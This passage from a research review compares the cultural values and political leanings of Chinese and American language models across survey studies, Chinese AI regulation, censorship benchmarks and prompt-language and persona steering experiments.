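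Their main chart supports this on all six dimensions, but it includes only statements on which the two groups disagreed. Leaving out every statement on which they agreed makes the groups look much further apart than they are. The paper also gives each model's average over all the relevant statements, on a scale from −2 to 2:

| Dimension | GPT-4.1 | Llama 3 | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
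| Power distance | −0.10 | −0.52 | −0.43 | −0.04 |
| Individualism | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Masculinity | −0.33 | −0.58 | −0.55 | 0.00 |
| Uncertainty avoidance | −0.67 | 0.07 | −0.11 | −0.48 |
| Long-term orientation | 0.18 | 1.09 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| Indulgence | −0.34 | 0.02 | 0.11 | −0.70 |

On five dimensions, the Chinese average still differs from the American one in the direction Hofstede's national scores predict, and on uncertainty avoidance the two averages are nearly equal. But on every dimension, the gap between GPT-4.1 and Llama 3 is larger than the gap between the American and Chinese averages. DeepSeek is often closer to Llama than to Qwen. Negru and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek and Qwen may reflect different sides of Chinese culture, or that DeepSeek's developers had an international audience in mind. Two models per country are too few to separate national differences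 from differences between the four companies.

*MÖVE* (2026), a German benchmark for public-sector use, found a regional difference on freedom in particular. An automatic classifier rated how favorably models wrote about freedom, and the median score was .83 for European models and .67 for Chinese models. A language model rating the same kind of text gave high marks on most values, and no model consistently wrote against any of the values.

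### How both findings can be right

Suppose Chinese people average 3 out of 10 on some question and Americans average 6, while Chinese models average 7 and American models average 8. The Chinese models score lower than the American models, just as Chinese people score lower than Americans. But both groups of models are closer to Americans than to Chinese people, and the Chinese models are closer to Americans than the American models are.

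Something like this happens in the *LLM-GLOBE* results. The table below gives the total gap between models and people across the nine dimensions, based on Karinshak and colleagues' published averages for the open-ended prompts. Smaller numbers mean a closer match.

| | Distance from Americans | Distance from Chinese people |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese models | 5.97 | 7.87 |
| American models | 7.60 | 9.94 |

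Chinese models are closer to Chinese people than American models are, and on seven of the nine dimensions the two groups of models differ in the same direction as the two countries. But the Chinese models are still closer to Americans than to Chinese people. Both patterns hold without the .372 correction for Chinese-language answers.

The finding that Chinese models are closer to Americans than to Chinese people is less certain than the direction of the differences. Without the scores for gender equality and assertiveness, the Chinese models would be closer to Chinese people. On gender equality, Chinese managers scored 3.68 out of 7, Americans 5.06 and both groups of models above 6. On assertiveness, Chinese managers scored much higher than anyone else. The human scores also date from 2004, and attitudes in both countries have probably changed since.

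*An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* also found that Chinese models matched American culture better than American models did, whether the prompt was in English or Chinese. It used Hofstede's questionnaire with 20 countries and 20 languages, and covered five American models and five Chinese ones, three of them sizes of Qwen 2.5. Its score, the deviation ratio, is the distance between a country's human scores and the 20-country average, divided by the distance between the model's scores and that country's human scores, so a higher ratio means a better match. Across all models, the United States scored 1.99, Germany came next with 1.13, and China had 0.87.

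The ratio's numerator is larger for a country with unusual values, so the United States and China could have different ratios even if the models missed both by the same number of points. This doesn't affect the comparison between Chinese and American models on the United States, because the numerator is the same for both.

The bigger limitation is that the prompt told each model to answer as an average person from the country in question. The result is about how well models imitate Americans on request. The researchers conclude that there is no reason to worry about Chinese models imposing misaligned values on users, because they can match American culture so well. That doesn't follow, since a good impression of an American reveals little about the advice a model gives when nobody has asked for one. (Luther and Brown's result for DeepSeek on the same questionnaire, also nearer the United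 States than China, comes up again with the effects of language and nationality.)

### What newer studies add

A model's values can be closer to Americans' than to other people's and still be far from everyone's. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) questioned 106 models in 625 scenarios and compared them with about 95,000 World Values Survey respondents, using Schwartz's ten values. Most models were further from their closest country than any two countries were from each other (at most .484). The models clustered at the edge of the human range, and most of the leading ones were nearest to a group, about a tenth of respondents, who prize stimulation, power and self-direction.

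The models' distances from the average person worldwide followed no obvious pattern by developer's country. A DeepSeek chat model was .92 from the average, Kimi K2 .945, GPT-4o .952 and GPT-5 .974, and stimulation ranked first for all four. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was much farther away at 1.505, while ByteDance's Doubao 1.5 (.536) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (.608) were much closer. These distances show that models from one country can differ greatly, but they can't alone show that Chinese and American models agree, because two models can be equally far from the average in different directions.

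Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, found a similar pattern when they tested twelve models with ten questions and a well-known map of world cultures. One axis of the map runs from survival values, such as economic security, to self-expression values, such as tolerance and personal freedom. All ten models that answered enough questions scored in the self-expression half. GPT-4o scored 3.66 on that axis, and the Chinese models Qwen2.5-7B and Yi-6B scored 3.38 and 3.28. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored only 1.28. The exact positions mean little, though, because changing the tone of the prompt could move a model by as much as 2.4 units.

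*Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) had models answer as people from different countries and compared the spread of their answers with real survey data. Qwen did worst on Chinese personas and best on Slovak ones, while Google's Gemma and the Polish model Bielik did best on Chinese personas. This agrees with other studies that found models don't favor their home country. But the result for Gemma, an American model, is hard to reconcile with a general pull towards American values. Imitating a population may be a different ability from resembling it by default.

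In *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms*, Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026) went beyond surveys and used eight tasks from cross-cultural psychology, including describing scenes and drawing pictures. They compared Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 with OpenAI's GPT-4o, using each company's image generator for the drawings. East Asians tend to mention more of the background in a scene and to prefer calm feelings to excited ones. The difference between the Chinese and American systems matched the human difference on seven of 18 measures, several of which involved calm feelings. On many of the others, the systems did not differ or differed in the opposite direction. Because the study included only one company per country, even the seven matches could reflect differences between Baidu and OpenAI rather than between countries.

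None of these studies repeats the design of Haslett and colleagues on models current in late 2026. The study by Wightman and colleagues comes closest in its choice of models, which include GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, but its respondents are almost all European. These studies therefore leave open whether today's Chinese models still answer more like Americans than like Chinese people.

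### Why Chinese models might lean American

The three causes Haslett and colleagues suggested (English web text, distillation and harmlessness training) are still conjecture. Later work is relevant to each, but none of it is conclusive.

*An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* found that models matched a country's values better when there was more web content in its main language. The correlation was very strong, but it depended heavily on the United States, which was far ahead of the other 19 countries on both measures. The match also correlated strongly with national GDP. There is better evidence that training text can influence models' opinions in general. *State media control influences large language models* reports that material scripted and curated by the Chinese state appears in training datasets, and that models are more favorable to governments in the languages of countries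 with less media freedom.

A shortage of Chinese text is a less convincing explanation. *The performances of the Chinese and U.S. Large Language Models* (2026) tested models including DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3-Max and GPT-5.1 on Chinese history, literature and poetry. The Chinese models generally did better, so they must have learned a good deal about Chinese culture. But a model can do well on questions about a culture's poetry without reflecting that culture's view of divorce, so English text could still be the main source of the models' values.

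As evidence of distillation, Haslett and colleagues cite an allegation by OpenAI and anecdotes of DeepSeek identifying itself as GPT-4. Even if Chinese companies did train on American models' outputs, their models wouldn't necessarily have acquired the American models' values. The known cases of models built from other models involve political topics, and the results are mixed. Ito and Takaguchi (2025), in *Exporting Ideologies via AI*, found that some models that Japanese companies had retrained from Chinese ones kept Chinese political correctness. Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* describes a model distilled from DeepSeek that acknowledged the detention of Uyghurs, which the DeepSeek model had denied.

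Harmlessness training fits the MFQ-2 result for care well, but removing care still left about two thirds of the gap. Harmlessness could also explain why models reject corporal punishment. It does not explain their tolerance of casual sex well unless "harm" is already defined in liberal terms, as Haslett and colleagues note themselves.

Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning tests this last cause more directly. Zhang, Chen and colleagues compared several model families this way and found that tuning always changed a model's values, but in different directions. It moved Qwen almost straight towards the human average and moved earlier Llama models in a substantially different direction. This is good evidence that fine-tuning matters, but it counts against the idea that standard fine-tuning pulls every model towards the same values. However, the study compared models with people worldwide,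 not with Americans in particular.

Researchers who find national differences also point to training. Kan and colleagues attribute the divergence between Chinese and Western models to pretraining and human feedback, while Negru and colleagues think fine-tuning is the more likely source. Since training could account for convergence and divergence equally well, citing it doesn't yet explain either. To separate the causes, researchers would have to start from one pretrained model, tune copies of it with and without harmlessness examples or another model's outputs, and give all the copies the same survey. Repeating this with base models trained on different mixtures of Chinese and English text would test the web explanation as well. Outsiders can do the tuning with open-weight models, but most can't train large base models from scratch.

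## Testing politically sensitive questions separately

Haslett and colleagues found that a developer's country made little difference to models' answers about sex, family and fairness. It may matter more for political questions, because Chinese law regulates what Chinese companies' services tell people about the state. If researchers averaged answers about Taiwan with answers about divorce, they could miss a large difference on Taiwan. They could also mistake a developer's compliance with the law for Chinese cultural values in its model.

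### What Chinese law requires

The main rules are the *Interim Measures for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service Management*, which the Cyberspace Administration of China issued with six other government bodies and which took effect on 15 August 2023. Article 4 of the Chinese text, *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法*, requires services to uphold "core socialist values". It bans content that incites people to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system, harms the country's image, incites separatism, or undermines national unity and social stability. Other parts of the article would be unremarkable in many countries, such as the bans on promoting terrorism and ethnic hatred and the duty to prevent discrimination.

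The rules cover only services offered to the public in China. An official question-and-answer document, *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》答记者问*, confirms that organisations are exempt if they develop or use the technology without offering it to the public there. An American firm that runs a downloaded Chinese model for its own staff is therefore exempt. But a developer may train one model for both markets, in which case users abroad also get the restrictions trained into it.

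Regulators have since made the requirements more detailed. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, translated a technical standard that includes guidelines for answering questions about China's political system and history. A finalised national standard, which CSET translated as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence*, adds more on personal data and copyright, though CSET doubts that China can enforce its stricter parts. The regulator also tests models itself by having them answer questions, many of them about sensitive topics and President Xi Jinping, according to The Decoder's *China orders AI companies to align their models with socialist values*.

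In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu looked for signs of these duties in models' responses. They asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics, repeating each question 100 times. When asked in Chinese, the Chinese models refused from 10% (ChatGLM) to 60% (BaiChuan) of the questions, while no American model refused more than 2.8%. Some answers were false. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for nuclear weapons technology.

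Censored text is also scarce on the Chinese web, so missing training data could explain some of this. However, Chinese models refused often in English too, and the language of the question affected refusals much less than whether the model was Chinese or American. The gap also shrank on 30 less sensitive topics, which suggests that the Chinese models weren't simply worse at answering. Pan and Xu add that ChatGLM, the only Chinese model released before the rules took effect, refused least, but one model is too few to show that the rules caused the change. They call their study observational and don't claim to have proved that regulation is responsible.

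### Sixty issues in two languages

A model that doesn't refuse a question can still take a side in its answer. In *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, Lim and Röttger (2026) measured which side models take when someone asks for help with writing. They grouped about 13,400 news articles by topic and chose 60 issues. The 30 about China came from American news and included the treatment of Uyghurs and Chinese investments in Africa. The 30 about the United States came from Chinese news and included gun violence and the plan to annex Greenland.

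The researchers inserted each issue into 100 everyday requests, such as a letter to a boss or the plot of a novel. With three framings of each issue and two languages, this made 36,000 prompts per model. They tested GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 from the United States and DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-3 from China. Gemini 2.5 Flash then labeled each text as a refusal or on a five-point scale from "only pro" to "only con". The researchers chose it because its labels best matched human labels on 500 texts.

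The table below, calculated from their published results, shows the percentage of texts that favored an issue minus the percentage that criticized it. A negative number means that more texts criticized the issue than favored it.

| Model | China issues, in English | China issues, in Chinese | US issues, in English | US issues, in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −22.2 | +13.4 | +11.6 | +19.0 |
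| Llama 3.3 | −27.8 | −10.6 | +3.1 | +8.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −18.0 | +23.2 | −5.5 | −13.6 |
| Qwen-3 | −14.3 | +28.2 | −5.8 | −16.1 |

In English, all four models, including the two Chinese ones, were more critical than favorable on the China issues. In Chinese, every model's answers shifted in China's favor, and only Llama's stayed negative overall. The developer's location also matters, since the Chinese models were more favorable to China and more critical of the United States than the other two in both languages.

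Lim and Röttger conclude that prompting in Chinese also makes models less favorable to the United States. In these totals, the Chinese models did become less favorable, but the American models became slightly more favorable. The US totals are a rough measure, though, because the set includes topics such as China's panda diplomacy and its cooperation with Russia, where a favorable text isn't praise for the United States.

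To compare the two influences, the researchers calculated the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the labels in English and Chinese, and then between those of American and Chinese models. The average was .0663 for language and .0559 for origin. The difference is statistically significant but small, at about an eighth of a standard deviation, and it hides large differences between issues:

| Issue | Effect of language | Effect of origin |
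|---|---|---|
| China's handling of COVID-19 | .229 | .021 |
| Xi Jinping's approach to governance | .224 | .088 |
| China's control over Tibet | .167 | .414 |
| The treatment of Uyghurs | .172 | .467 |

Lim and Röttger write in their summary that language matters more than the developer's country on China-related issues, particularly sovereignty and human rights. But in their figures for Tibet and the Uyghurs, the developer's country matters more, and both differences are statistically significant. These figures help reconcile their results with those of Pan and Xu, who found that the developer's country mattered more than language. Pan and Xu chose many of their questions because the Chinese government had censored the subject, while most of the 60 news issues are less sensitive. The developer's country seems to matter most on the subjects the state controls most tightly.

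Like Negru and colleagues, Lim and Röttger tested only two models per country. They acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of a model's origin from the effects of the training data and methods that come with it.

### Why American models change their answers in Chinese

OpenAI and Anthropic have no duty to uphold core socialist values, yet their models are friendlier to Beijing when prompted in Chinese. *State media control influences large language models* presents evidence that the cause is training text. To measure the effect, the researchers asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in Chinese and in English, translated each pair of answers into one language, and had nine research assistants pick the answer more favorable to the Chinese government. They chose the answer to the Chinese prompt 75.3% of the time. On questions that weren't about China, they chose it about half the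 time, so the result doesn't come from a generally warmer tone in Chinese.

A language model judged the Chinese answer more favorable in 84.0% of pairs for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus. These percentages don't measure how much more favorable it was, and both answers in a pair could be critical.

The researchers had expected more favorable answers in Chinese because of the paper's earlier studies of training text. In CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training models, 1.64% of the Chinese documents shared long passages with news that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. The share reached almost 24% among documents that mentioned certain leaders and political institutions. Further training on 6,400 scripted news articles was enough to make Llama 2's answers in Chinese more favorable than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Other Chinese text had a weaker effect.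 Nobody outside the companies knows how closely this experiment resembles how they train commercial models, but it shows that state media can make a model's answers more favorable without any instruction from the developer.

An extreme example comes from a French test, *Europe, we have a problem* (Mendès France, 2026), which collected more than 4,400 answers from models that European companies offer. When asked in Chinese about camps in Xinjiang, Mistral Medium denied that they existed in 69 of 70 answers. It never did so in French or English, although the test collected far fewer answers in those languages. American models denied the camps in only 2 of 138 answers. A Western model can therefore give different political answers in different languages, and models from different Western companies can respond very differently to questions in Chinese.

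### Two company tests from autumn 2026

Newer models show a similar mixture of influences. *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026) reports a study in which Vals AI, a benchmarking company, asked models hundreds of sensitive questions about China in English, Russian, Spanish, and Simplified and Traditional Chinese. Vals AI let the models answer freely and scored their "pro-China lean" from −1 to +1.

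The six models that leaned furthest towards China all came from Chinese companies, with DeepSeek R1 first and Qwen3.8 Max second. But the ten Chinese models in the main ranking were spread widely. Xiaomi's MiMo V2.6 Pro leaned less towards China than three American models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. When asked whether China violates human rights, GLM-5.3 Flash, from the Chinese company Z.ai, answered with a plain yes and described the violations as extensively documented.

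Most models, both American and Chinese, were more favorable to China in Simplified Chinese than in English, and the difference was much larger in the Chinese models. In English, Chinese models generally leaned less toward China when they were told that a US company was using them or were run inside software for coding agents. Forcing models to answer yes or no sometimes changed the results substantially, and more of the models then reasoned about what answer the tester expected. A single score for a model's political lean therefore depends heavily on the test's format.

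How refusals are scored also affects the ranking. Vals AI lets readers count a refusal as neutral, as fully pro-China, or not at all. The choice matters most for DeepSeek's latest model, which refuses often. Other recent Chinese models rarely refuse and often endorse official positions instead.

The German company Aleph Alpha published its own benchmark on 28 September. According to Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026), the benchmark used 967 hand-picked questions on subjects such as Tiananmen Square, Taiwan and internet censorship. An automatic grader classified each answer as a balanced explanation, a repetition of the Chinese Communist Party's position, an evasion or a refusal. Six models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot gave balanced answers to only 17% to 41% of the questions. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused about two thirds of them. The Chinese models'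 answers to general questions unrelated to China were mostly balanced.

Claude Sonnet 5 scored 70% and Mistral Small 92%. The 22-point gap between these two Western models is nearly as wide as the range among the Chinese ones, so "balanced" must depend on more than whether a model repeats the Chinese government's position. A refusal also lowers a model's score as much as propaganda does, although the two affect readers very differently.

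Both companies have a commercial interest in the subject. Vals AI earns its money from evaluation and presents its results as a help to companies and governments choosing a model. Aleph Alpha's interest is more direct, because it sells "sovereign" AI to governments and businesses as an alternative to foreign models. It released its own model, Kolibri, five days after the benchmark, according to the date in Kumar (2026), *Aleph Alpha Kolibri*. This interest is a reason to check the benchmark's questions and grading, and Aleph Alpha has published its method and sample answers. Lim and Röttger and Vals AI also found, using other questions, that Chinese models lean towards Beijing.

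### Whose standard counts as neutral

Chinese critics object that such comparisons treat a Western view as neutral and everything else as biased. According to Christian Daily International's *China's propaganda is already shaping what AI tells the world*, researchers at the Beijing Institute of Technology tested ChatGPT in Chinese in 2023 and concluded that it produced biased commentary about China, which they blamed on training data that is mostly English and carries a Western worldview. China Daily's *Dividing AI into 'virtuous' West, 'sinister' others risky algorithm* (2026), a reply to a Guardian article, argues more broadly that Western critics judge AI by its country of origin and overlook the failures of American models.

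The objection is fair for some of the definitions. Vals AI counts an answer as pro-China if it agrees with official positions, sides with government authority, or describes the Chinese government positively "from a Western liberal-democratic perspective". The company is open about this standard, but many people in China would reject it. An answer could also agree with an official position because the position is true. Comparing Chinese answers with English ones also can't show that the English answers are unbiased. The flyingpenguin blog post *State media control influences LLMs just look at George Washington* argues that English sources carry American national myths in the same way.

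Lim and Röttger largely avoid the problem by examining both countries, taking each country's issues from the other's news, and comparing models with one another instead of with a supposedly neutral answer. They found bias in both directions, including American models that wrote more favorably about the United States, which a test with questions only about China can't detect.

The objection is much weaker on matters of fact. The claim that Liu Xiaobo was a Japanese weapons scientist is false whatever one's political outlook. The objection is also less convincing when a model abandons the question. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* describes models that recited China's official positions when asked about human rights or opposition in another country. On sensitive topics, Kimi did this in about one answer in three and DeepSeek in about one in four. A fairer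 test would report false statements, refusals and changes of subject separately from opinions, and would ask equally awkward questions about several governments.

### What political answers reveal about cultural values

A government's position can differ from its people's values. The studies of political lean compare models with official statements, with a grader's idea of balance, or with other models, but none compares them with a sample of Chinese people. That comparison would be hard to make because the World Values Survey's Chinese data on political regimes has gaps. A model's answer that repeats Beijing's view of Taiwan may or may not match the average Chinese person's view, and it is even weaker evidence of how that person weighs family duty against a career.

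A model's political leanings can also differ from its general values in practice. Every Chinese model that Haslett and colleagues tested, including models from DeepSeek and Moonshot, leaned towards Americans on general values. Newer models from both companies are among the six that leaned furthest towards China in the Vals AI study. The two studies tested different versions, so this is only suggestive, but a model could easily hold liberal views on divorce while repeating the Chinese government's position on Tibet.

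Even well-meant attempts to correct a Western skew can mix cultural and political questions. China Media Project's *How AI is tested for loyalty* (2025) looks at C-Eval and CMMLU, two Chinese benchmarks that test models on subjects such as Chinese literature, traditional medicine and traffic rules. CMMLU also has a section on security, with questions about China's military and American strategy. Training a model to do well on the whole benchmark may change the model's political answers as well as its knowledge of Chinese life.

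Political lean is therefore good evidence of how a model handles political subjects but weak evidence of its cultural values. Some developers have already fine-tuned Qwen models to reduce their pro-China lean, with partial success according to Ozerov. Researchers could test how closely political lean and cultural values are connected by giving the original and fine-tuned models the same general values survey and checking whether their answers about family, religion and fairness differ.

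## Changing the prompt's language and the nationality it assigns

Haslett and colleagues found that the prompt's language and the nationality it assigned affected the models' American lean much more than the developer's country did. But if a model answers differently in Chinese, its answers aren't necessarily closer to those of Chinese people.

### Moving, and moving closer

The basic test is the six-condition design that Haslett and colleagues used, which combines two prompt languages, English and Chinese, with an American persona, a Chinese persona or no nationality. The prompts without a nationality provide a baseline for measuring the effect of a persona. The design tests each persona in both languages because a Chinese persona prompt written in Chinese changes both the nationality and the language, so on its own it can't show which one caused the result.

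Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, offer a simple way to score what happens next. Let B be the model's answer to the plain English question, R its answer under the cultural frame, H the answers of the target population, and d a distance from 0 to 1. Then

shift = d(R, B)

gain = d(B, H) − d(R, H)

Suppose a model rates the justifiability of divorce 7 out of 10 when the prompt mentions no country, and people in the target country average 4. A persona that lowers the rating to 5 produces a shift of two points and a gain of two points, since the rating is now two points closer to the average. A persona that lowers it to 1 would seem three times as effective to an evaluator who reported only the shift, which is six points, but its gain is zero because the rating is now as far below the average as it was above it.

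Early work found that the prompt's language and the nationality it assigns both had some effect. Tao and colleagues, in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023), reproduced real differences between countries with a simple prompt that assigned a nationality, but warned that the result might depend on their use of English and on the prompt's phrasing. Zhong and colleagues found that models answered fairly consistently within one language but differently in English and Chinese. Neither result shows how language and assigned nationality work together.

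### Six models in six conditions

Luther and Brown ran the full design in *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior*, with two DeepSeek models and four from OpenAI. In each condition, 20 simulated respondents answered Hofstede's 24 questions, for 17,280 answers across the study. A set of answers strongly matches a country if it differs from Hofstede's published scores for that country by a total of 90 points or less. The United States and China are 236 points apart in those scores, so no set of answers can strongly match both.

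DeepSeek-V3 and V3.1 gave answers closer to those of the United States than to those of China in all six conditions. Surprisingly, when the prompt told V3, in Chinese, that it was Chinese, its answers came within 63.25 points of the United States, the closest match to Americans in the whole study.

The only strong match with China came from GPT-4.1 when the researchers asked in Chinese and named no nationality. Its answers were 89.25 points from China, which barely qualifies. With the scoring constants from Luther and Brown's companion paper, the same answers would be about 101 points away.

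The table shows each model's distance from China, where a smaller number means a closer match.

| Model | English, no nationality | English, Chinese persona | Chinese, no nationality | Chinese, Chinese persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 298.5 | 176.75 | 233.5 | 243.25 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 245.25 | 170.5 | 195.75 | 221.5 |
| GPT-4 | 127.75 | 161 | 227.75 | 230 |
| GPT-4.1 | 240 | 160.5 | 89.25 | 93.25 |
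| GPT-4o | 215.5 | 114.75 | 186 | 122.25 |
| GPT-5 | 222.75 | 164.25 | 213 | 148.75 |
| Total | 1,349.75 | 947.75 | 1,145.25 | 1,059 |

A Chinese persona reduced the total distance by 29.8% in English but by only 7.5% in Chinese, partly because the models started closer to China in Chinese. The persona's effects in Chinese also partly cancelled out, since it brought GPT-4o and GPT-5 about 64 points closer each but moved the other four models between 2 and 26 points further away. In English, it brought every model except GPT-4 closer.

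Giving the models an American persona in English made their overall match with Americans 4.2% worse. Luther and Brown attribute this to four of the six models already matching the United States strongly, which left them little room to improve. But all four got worse, three of them by more than 40 points, and a lack of room to improve would explain only why they didn't gain.

Two features of the method affect these figures. The first is the "average person" wording in the system prompt and some of the questions. Because of it, the condition with no nationality isn't a completely neutral baseline, and a model with a Chinese persona is partly describing Chinese people, which is a different task from answering as one of them.

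The other feature is the temperature of 2. Temperature T replaces each option's probability p with one proportional to p^(1/T), which flattens the distribution. Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026) point out in *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* that flattening also tends to pull the average answer towards the middle of the scale. Suppose that, on a five-point scale, a model would pick option 1 in 80% of runs, option 2 in 15% and option 3 in 5%. At a temperature of 2, these shares become about 59%, 26% and 15%, and the average answer rises from 1.25 to 1.55. Hofstede's formulas multiply each question's average by 25 to 40, so this one question could move a dimension by 8 to 12 points without any change in the model's preferences.

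### Three releases from one company

The study also gives some early evidence on whether values stay stable across versions, because it tested three OpenAI models: GPT-4, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5. In English with no assigned nationality, GPT-4 was closer to China, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 were closer to the United States. In Chinese, GPT-4 and GPT-5 were closer to the United States, while GPT-4.1 was closer to China. The changes between versions therefore depended on the prompt's language.

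Some of this could be noise. In *The American Ghost in the Machine*, Luther and Brown put the same English questions to the same three models, with 50 simulated respondents each. GPT-4.1 was 107.79 points from the United States, compared with 155 in the other paper. The scoring constants explain about 12 points of that 47-point difference, and the rest comes from differences in the model's answers. A 35-point gap between two versions may therefore be only run-to-run variation.

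Other changes are too large and consistent to explain that way. GPT-4 scored 52 points higher than GPT-4.1 on long-term orientation in one paper and 49 points higher in the other. The constants can't produce a difference between two models. GPT-5 also scored far below GPT-4 in both papers. OpenAI's models probably began answering these questions differently after GPT-4, but the data don't show whether the cause was new training text, new fine-tuning or something else.

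### Eleven languages

*LLMs and Cultural Values*, by Bulté and Rigouts Terryn, suggests that the nationality in a prompt matters more than its language. The researchers tested ten models in 11 languages, each paired with a country or region, and compared three kinds of prompt. The first was in the local language and asked for the perspective of "a human". The second was also in the local language but asked for the perspective of, say, a Turkish person. The third was in English and asked for the Turkish person's perspective.

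They first checked, for each question, whether the models' answers varied between countries as people's answers do. A correlation of 1 would mean that the models' and people's answers varied in step, and 0 would mean that the two patterns were unrelated.

| Prompt | Hofstede's dimensions | World Values Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Local language, "a human" | .10 | .23 |
| Local language, named nationality | .28 | .38 |
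| English, named nationality | .53 | .44 |

Changing the language alone changed the models' answers about as much as changing the nationality did. But the changes had little to do with how people in those countries differ, so they brought the models' answers only slightly closer to those people's. When the prompt named a nationality, using the local language made the match worse than using English.

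The researchers then compared the whole pattern of answers to 23 World Values Survey questions for each country separately. The two prompts that assigned a nationality did about equally well, with average correlations of .57 in the local language and .55 in English, against .47 for language alone. Combining language and nationality therefore brought no clear gain over nationality alone, on average.

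China was an exception. The correlation with Chinese respondents was .38 for a prompt in Chinese without a persona, .43 for an English prompt with a Chinese persona, and .53 for a prompt in Chinese with that persona. Across Luther and Brown's six models combined, the English prompt with a Chinese persona instead gave the lowest total distance. The studies used different questions and mostly different models, so it would be unwise to recommend either prompt as the best way to represent Chinese people.

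They agree that steering is incomplete. Even when the prompt was in Chinese and asked for a Chinese person's perspective, the models' answers correlated at .73 with Americans'. In most conditions, whatever country the prompt named, the answers stayed closest to those of people in the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan. Japanese respondents answered these questions much like those in the other three countries. This tendency was similar in models from American, French and Chinese companies. All ten models date from 2024 or earlier, so the exact figures may not hold for current ones.

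Models left this group mainly under Arabic framing. When the English prompt asked for an Arab person's perspective, the correlation with Americans fell to .47. The correlation was only .48 with Egyptians, the reference population, but .67 with Iranians and .62 with Turks. The prompt seems to have moved the models towards more religious and traditional answers in general, rather than towards Egyptian answers in particular. The comparison is slightly uneven because the survey in Egypt left out four of the 23 questions, all about sex.

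### Pretending to be someone, or predicting them

Wedgwood and colleagues tested whether "answer as a Jordanian" and "how would a Jordanian answer?" are equivalent prompts, as researchers often assume. They put 101 questions based on the World Values Survey to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. They used 13 pairs of language and country, including Arabic with Egypt, Jordan and Morocco, Chinese with China, and English with Britain, Kenya and the United States.

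The table gives the average gain over the plain English question. The highest possible value is 1, and a negative number means the answers moved away from the target population.

| Framing | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local language only | −.005 | −.010 | .012 | −.034 |
| "I am from …" | .007 | .018 | .038 | −.007 |
| "Answer as if you are from …" | .031 | .019 | .059 | .020 |
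| "How do you think someone from … would answer?" | .073 | .019 | .075 | .034 |

Changing only the prompt's language barely helped, as in the study by Bulté and Rigouts Terryn. Asking for a prediction worked best for every model except Claude, which did about equally well with all three country prompts. For GPT-5.4 and Gemini, asking for a prediction worked better than role play in all 13 pairs. These models evidently have information about other populations that a persona prompt doesn't fully bring out.

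The gains are small compared with the shifts. GPT-5.4's answers moved by an average of .261 when it made predictions, and only .073 of that brought them closer to the target. But the method limits how large the gain can be, because each model answer is a single option while the human answers are spread over several. The 21,008 answers work out to one for each combination of model, question, pair and framing, so without repeated runs, some of the shift could be random variation. Gemini's top score is also weaker evidence because it gave a usable answer to only 79% of the prediction prompts, compared with GPT-5.4's 97%.

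Steering worked best on questions about religion, where countries differ widely and their reputations are well known. It worked much less well on trust in institutions. GPT-5.4 failed to predict the unusually high trust that Chinese respondents reported, even though China was among the countries with the larger overall gains. All four models did poorly on Britain, Canada and the United States, and Qwen's predictions there were worse than its unsteered English answers. The models' default answers are already fairly close to those of people in these countries, so a useful adjustment has to be small and precise.

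Every country prompt was in the local language, so the study can't show whether a prediction about Chinese people would be more accurate in English. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* varied language separately by giving each country role in English, Chinese and the country's own language, but it used role play throughout.

### What makes steering more accurate

A country's name gives a model very little information, so Abels and colleagues replaced it with information about what individual people value. They took real respondents to the World Values Survey, turned some of each person's answers into short descriptions, and put these into the prompt. They then asked the model other questions from the survey and averaged its predicted answers over many such personas.

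Tests of the method covered 12 models and ten places, from Sweden and Japan to Jordan and Ghana. In most cases it predicted average answers better than a country's name or a list of characteristics such as age and education. The improvement was largest for populations the models had initially matched badly, such as Ghana's. Adding nationality to a persona built with this method made little difference.

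The personas still gave answers that were too alike. To correct this, Abels and colleagues adjusted the probabilities afterwards:

q(k) ∝ p(k)^(1/T) × exp(β × k)

Here p(k) is the model's original probability for option k on the scale. The first part flattens the distribution, as a higher temperature would. The second part tilts it towards one end of the scale, with β set to restore the original average answer. The result has a spread more like that of human answers. The researchers estimated T for each question from the other questions, so they didn't fit the correction to the answers it had to match.

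The method needs survey data from the population it imitates, which limits its use as a remedy. It shows that a model can extend a person's known values to new questions, but the calibration can't fix an average that was already wrong. The extra variety comes from a statistical correction, not from the model. The ten places included Taiwan but not mainland China.

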